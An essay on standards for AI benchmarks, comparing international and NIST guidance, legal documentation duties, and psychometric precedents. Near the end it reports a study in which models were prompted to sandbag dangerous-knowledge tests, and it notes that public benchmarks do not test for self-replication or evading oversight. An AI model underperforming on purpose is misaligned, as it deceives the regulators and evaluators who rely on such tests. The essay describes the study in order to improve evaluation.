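### An international guide, and the tests it leaves out

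The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued a guide for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The guide builds on NIST's draft and is advisory, with no penalty for ignoring it. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the guide as the network's first best-practice document.

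It recommends that evaluators keep the model's inputs and outputs, the judge model's logs, the exact version of the code, and the name of the company that served the model. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question may reflect those safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. The record should include settings they tried and abandoned, so that a reader could see if a published score was, for example, the best of 20 attempts.

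The guide also warns that automation can change what people choose to measure. A program can check whether an essay mentions five facts more easily than whether its argument is persuasive, so evaluators may end up counting facts. The guide advises them to choose automatic grading deliberately and to compare it with human marking on a representative sample.

One piece of advice is to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, because a provider may be running a degraded version of the model. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores disagree will miss any fault that makes them agree. For example, a contaminated benchmark could give the developer and the evaluator the same inflated score.

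The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of capability. It doesn't explain how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes:

- tests of agents
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- assessments that need specialist expertise
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way

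The last exclusion probably covers many stereotype tests, including BBQ, because they measure a tendency rather than an ability. Excluding agents leaves out the benchmarks where the harness matters most. The guide does say that many of its practices apply to these benchmarks, and it refers readers to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist. AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

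Following all this advice takes time and money, and the guide doesn't specify which parts a small evaluator should do first. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, suggests that evaluators start by asking what result would change the next step, and run light tests first to see whether more thorough ones are worthwhile.

### Drafts and formal standards

NIST has begun to cover some of the missing kinds of test in two drafts, neither of which is binding. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, announces a draft on studies of how much AI helps people, open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST's AI centre now uses. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing assessments of AI systems, including agents, around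 an organisation's own goals.

Another NIST draft offers templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST plans to submit it to a standards organisation as the basis for a voluntary standard, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A benchmark's creators could use a dataset template to describe their items. But templates for datasets and models, like the documents proposed in 2018, have no obvious place to describe the grader, the harness or the meaning of a score.

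The Princeton comment cites ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An evaluator can adopt that definition but still has to choose the tasks, the conditions and an acceptable failure rate. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, NIST asks reviewers how a new standard should fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

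### Who has to document what

In the table, fairness means that the test is fair to the groups of people it is supposed to represent, and explainability means being able to trace and interpret its scores.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What to document | Fairness or explainability of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, once these rules apply | Test data, procedures, metrics and signed reports | Fairness: providers must check test data for bias and representativeness |
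| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model providers | Evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics, results and method for finding limitations | Neither directly |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | Evidence of validity and reproducibility | Neither by name, though validity helps readers interpret a score |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | Neither |
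| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Safety framework and critical incidents | Not among its main duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Not among its main duties |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Nobody; voluntary | Objectives, benchmark choice, settings, uncertainty and limits on claims | Explainability: item-level results and transcripts; critics want more on discrimination |
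| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guide | Nobody; voluntary | What the benchmark measures, versions, settings, abandoned attempts and full logs | Explainability: logs and validity checks; no specific advice on fairness between groups |

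## Should benchmarks meet the same standards as the systems they test?

The law places nearly all its duties on companies that develop or sell AI, and critics of benchmarks disagree about what to ask of the people who write them. Some want benchmarks to meet the same standards of transparency, fairness and explainability as AI systems. Others see a benchmark as a measuring instrument, which needs a stated margin of error and evidence that it measures the right thing. The requirements could also depend on how much is at stake, so that a test that can keep a product off the market needs much more evidence behind it than one that helps a student choose between two ideas.

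### The case for equal standards

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) explicitly call for benchmarks to meet the same standards as the AI systems they test. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own names.

A claim about an AI system is only as well supported as the test behind it. One study examined a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Most of the positive training images showed these drains, and the model's performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A hospital could have read a complete and honest model card and still bought a system that was best at spotting patients whom doctors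 had already treated.

Benchmarks also influence what people build. Freiesleben and Zezulka note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that a new machine learning method usually has to beat the best existing score before other researchers accept it. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blogs now largely define the state of the art, and developers choose which benchmarks to highlight in them. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of medical benchmarks that found none for the clinical tasks doctors most wanted help with. If developers mostly improve what they can measure, progress on those tasks may be slow.

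Poor benchmark results can also reduce funding for AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of the slump in AI funding after 1987 to a US defence agency's speech benchmark, on which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods.

The review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't show how common bad benchmarks are. The researchers started from well-cited critical papers and followed the citations, and by default they left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, so their collection will consist almost entirely of complaints. The surveys by Bean and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues are better guides to how often benchmarks go wrong.

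Equal standards would also not fix some of the review's nine problem areas. Better documentation would help with poorly described data and make it harder to pick flattering results, but it would do little about saturation, when the best models all score close to 100%, or about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Eriksson and colleagues call for equal treatment, but they end the review with a slightly different request, for a standard way to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust in a particular use. They don't think everyone needs to use the same benchmarks.

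### Tests of people as a precedent

Psychologists and schools have standards for tests of people. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The 2014 edition begins with validity, reliability and fairness. Later chapters cover documentation and the rights and responsibilities of test takers and users.

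In this tradition, validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. A reading test score may be good evidence that a pupil needs extra help but poor evidence that the pupil's teacher teaches badly. A school that wants to use the scores for both purposes needs evidence that they are valid for each.

Test developers and test users have different duties. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), which covers an earlier edition of the Standards, explains that the chapters on constructing tests deal mainly with developers' responsibilities and those on applications mainly with users'. For AI, a benchmark's creators would be responsible for its questions and grader. A company that quoted the score in a bid for a hospital contract would have to show that the score was relevant to the hospital.

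The publisher's description of the 2014 edition mentions a tension between companies' wish to keep their scoring algorithms secret and test users' need to evaluate them, for example when software marks essays. Anyone who uses a commercial judge model has the same problem.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) defends comparing benchmarks to psychological tests because both try to measure something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning. But the same question can measure different things in a person and a model. A student who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to talk to patients and notice when something looks wrong, so the result is evidence of those skills too, whereas a model may pass without them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) similarly argues that the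 statistical links between the questions and the underlying abilities can differ between people and models, which makes the scores worse at predicting anything else.

The chapter on test takers' rights is also hard to apply to benchmarks. Rights such as notice and appeal would go to the developer of the tested system, but the people most at risk from a wrong score may be patients or job applicants who have never heard of the test.

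The two kinds of test usually have different aims, too. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) observes that psychological testing aims to establish what a score means, whereas benchmark creators mostly want to rank models, and they put more weight on breadth, scale and difficulty. This difference doesn't excuse current practice, but it does mean that a rule copied from educational testing might require evidence that someone who only wants a ranking doesn't need.

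### Standards for a measuring instrument

One argument against using the same standards is that a hiring system turns down applicants, who can reasonably ask why, while a benchmark doesn't make decisions about anyone. People who hold this view can still accept that tests need strict standards, but object to borrowing the ones set for AI systems.

Standards written for AI systems could easily be too strict for benchmarks. Results for each demographic group are essential for a face-recognition system but make little sense for a set of sorting problems in Python. The standards could also be too lax. A model that gets 94% of answers right may be good enough for many jobs, but a benchmark with a 94% accurate answer key may be unable to distinguish between models two points apart. A buyer would do better to ask a benchmark's creators how often the grader makes mistakes, how much scores vary between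 runs and which conclusions the score supports.

The claim that a benchmark decides nothing is weaker if the benchmark has a pass mark. If a company's policy is to release any model that scores above 90%, a person chose that threshold, but the score then mostly determines whether a model is released. An error in the answer key can then have the same effect as a fault in the system.

Cost is a more practical objection to high standards of any kind. A company can hire staff to write documentation, but many benchmarks are made by small academic teams that give them away. Esposito and Zhang explain why such teams do too little checking. Everyone who relies on a benchmark gains from its accuracy, but its creators receive only a fraction of that benefit, so they stop spending when another dollar would bring them less than a dollar in return.

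Suppose spending *I* thousand dollars on checking a benchmark gives its users a total benefit of 20√*I* thousand dollars. Spending $100,000 maximizes the benefit minus the cost. If the creators receive a fifth of the benefit, they do best by spending only $4,000. The numbers are invented, but the gap appears whenever creators can't charge for most of the value of their work.

If a rule required teams to spend $100,000 without giving them the money, some would stop making benchmarks, and more of the remaining benchmarks would come from large AI companies, which have a stake in the results. Esposito and Zhang recommend sustained public funding instead. The objection about cost doesn't apply to every requirement, since recording who wrote the questions and when costs almost nothing.

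### Can a flawed test still rank models?

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because their creators offer no good evidence of what they measure. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and reproduce social biases. But he argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title, that flawed benchmarks have been surprisingly good at ranking models.

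His main example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Models that did well on it also tended to do well on other image collections. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy figures, however, differed between datasets.

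Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a similar result from 2019. Researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, and models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points while their ranking hardly changed. A buyer choosing the better of two models could ignore the drop. But if a regulator had required 75% accuracy, a model that scored 80% on the old test would have passed, then failed on the new one with 66% to 69%.

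Hardt's defence depends on conditions that many current benchmarks don't meet. In the ImageNet comparisons, competing methods used the same training data. But developers now train models on huge collections of web text, so one model's training data may include far more material like the test than another's. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples just before the test to even out this difference. That is practical for models anyone can download, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial model unless the developer allows it.

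Rankings are also less stable when a leaderboard combines many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the share of head-to-head comparisons they win on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them, so A leads by 60% to 40%. The operator then adds model C, which is weaker than B on every task but beats A on the two tasks A lost to B. B now leads with seven wins out of ten to A's six, although neither model has changed.

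The last condition concerns marking. Judge models favour their own answers, and researchers can correct for this by having people mark a sample. But Hardt reports that if the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. A team with a judge and 500 human-marked answers could do no better than a team with 1,000 and no judge.

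Hardt is therefore not defending the scores in a typical product launch. In Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary of his view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but not beyond repair. His evidence does suggest an easier standard for benchmark creators who claim only to rank models. They could show that the models rank in the same order on new questions, without solving the harder problem of what a score of 70% means.

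### The poor record of voluntary documentation

Most proposals for better benchmarks rely heavily on documentation, but AI companies' experience with it has been discouraging. In the study of model cards that Hofmann and colleagues cite, only about one card in 180 had a risk statement of its own.

The companies behind the models aren't much more transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The average was 41 (40 in the project's paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models.

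Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The overall average was 41, so the other nine companies must have averaged about 50, and the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Meta still dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer improved under the same stricter indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

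Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest, possibly because business customers ask more questions, although four companies is a small sample. Most benchmark creators have no paying customers to ask such questions.

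This record is a good reason not to rely on voluntary forms. It is weaker evidence against documentation itself, since IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But even full documentation might not have exposed the chest drains, because someone had to look at the images to find them. If a form had included a question about misleading clues in the X-rays, the creators could have truthfully answered that they knew of none.

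### Standards that rise with the decision

A standard that depends on how people use a score fits with educational testing theory. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane argues that more ambitious claims require more support. The claim that a model is safe to release to the public needs far more support than the claim that it got 12 more questions right than the previous model, which needs little beyond a working grader.

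Koyejo applies similar reasoning to AI and asks who is harmed when a benchmark is wrong. A development team may use a benchmark to see whether a change has improved its model, and an error then wastes one of the team's training runs. But when a benchmark is used to certify that a system is ready for use, an error harms people who had no part in the testing.

This problem is hardest for regulators. A company that distrusts a score can run a small pilot before committing, but a regulator often needs the evidence before anyone uses the system. Developers will also train their models to do well on whatever test the regulations require. Koyejo notes that certificates exist for some narrow areas, such as medical devices and aviation, but that nobody has yet built a general one for AI systems with open-ended uses.

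Holding benchmarks to these standards is difficult because their creators can't control how others use them. ImageNet became a standard benchmark after a competition succeeded beyond expectations. For decades, researchers tested image-processing software on a photograph from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, reportedly because somebody walked in with a copy when they needed a picture. If the standards a benchmark must meet depend on its creator's original purpose, a casual choice can become very influential without ever being seriously checked.

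It makes more sense to give the extra duties to whoever relies on the score. A company that uses a student's benchmark to support a safety claim knows what it is claiming and has the money to check the test. Companies will sometimes say the score was only one of many considerations. A regulator could then ask whether a different score would have changed the decision and, if so, treat the use as high-stakes.

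Every benchmark developer should meet a minimum documentation standard, because later users can't reconstruct some facts. If a student builds a benchmark without recording which dialect the annotators spoke, a company using it five years later may be unable to find out, however much it spends. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) proposes a minimum checklist for all test developers. The most useful entries would be facts that are easy to record during development but can't be recovered later.

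### A student's benchmark and a release test

Suppose a doctoral student writes 300 questions to test whether language models understand Yoruba proverbs. Suppose also that a government lets companies release a model only if it scores below 20% on a secret test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Supporters of the three positions might ask for the following.

| Position | Student's proverb test | Release test |
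|---|---|---|
| Equal standards | A full card, results for different groups of speakers, explanations of the marks and an outside audit | The same, with as much publication as the rules require for the model |
| Instrument standards | A definition of "understanding", evidence that the answers are right, and error rates | The same kinds of evidence, but the questions can stay secret |
| Rising standards | A short card that warns against using the score to choose a product | An independent audit, enough questions for a firm verdict, checks for deliberate failure and a route of appeal |

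These views differ most in how much work they require of the student. If three Yoruba speakers each spent five minutes checking every question, the work would take 75 hours. Someone who wants the same measurement standards for every test would probably require this check, and a supporter of equal standards would require the audit as well. Under rising standards, the student could check a sample and report having done so, since a few bad questions hardly matter if the purpose is to learn which kinds of proverb models get wrong.

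If a phone company later advertises its assistant as "fluent in Yoruba culture" on the strength of this test, a supporter of equal standards could fairly say that a proper audit at the start would have prevented the problem. But most student benchmarks are never used in advertising, and if this one is, the phone company can pay for the 75 hours.

Equal standards are hard to apply to the release test because some of its questions need to stay secret. Requiring the questions to be as open as a description of the model could help people build weapons. Supporters of equal standards could exempt dangerous material, but they would then be asking for something different from a test than from a system.

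Instrument standards and rising standards require different levels of precision here. Suppose a model gets 17% on a 200-question release test with a limit of 20%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the 95% range is roughly 12% to 22%. A laboratory that reports this range has described its measurement properly, but the government still can't rule out that the model's true rate is above the limit. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 600 questions, and there is a reason to require that many only if the standard is based on the decision the test has to support.

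A developer also has a motive to make its model do badly, because a low score counts as a pass. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on tests of harmless knowledge. Unlike the student, the government would need to check for this, for example by training the model briefly on similar questions to see whether hidden knowledge appears.

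A benchmark can also wrongly fail a model. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that a developer may hold back a model because of an untrustworthy score. If the answer key for the weapons test wrongly marked harmless replies as dangerous, a safe and useful model could fail. The developer should therefore be able to have an independent expert examine the disputed questions.

Even if every test met high standards, the government might not have the right tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None of the questions covered self-replication or evading human oversight. Governments and companies may have private tests for these, but a regulator who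 relied on the public benchmarks could have no evidence about whether a model would try to escape human control, even if every benchmark were perfectly documented.
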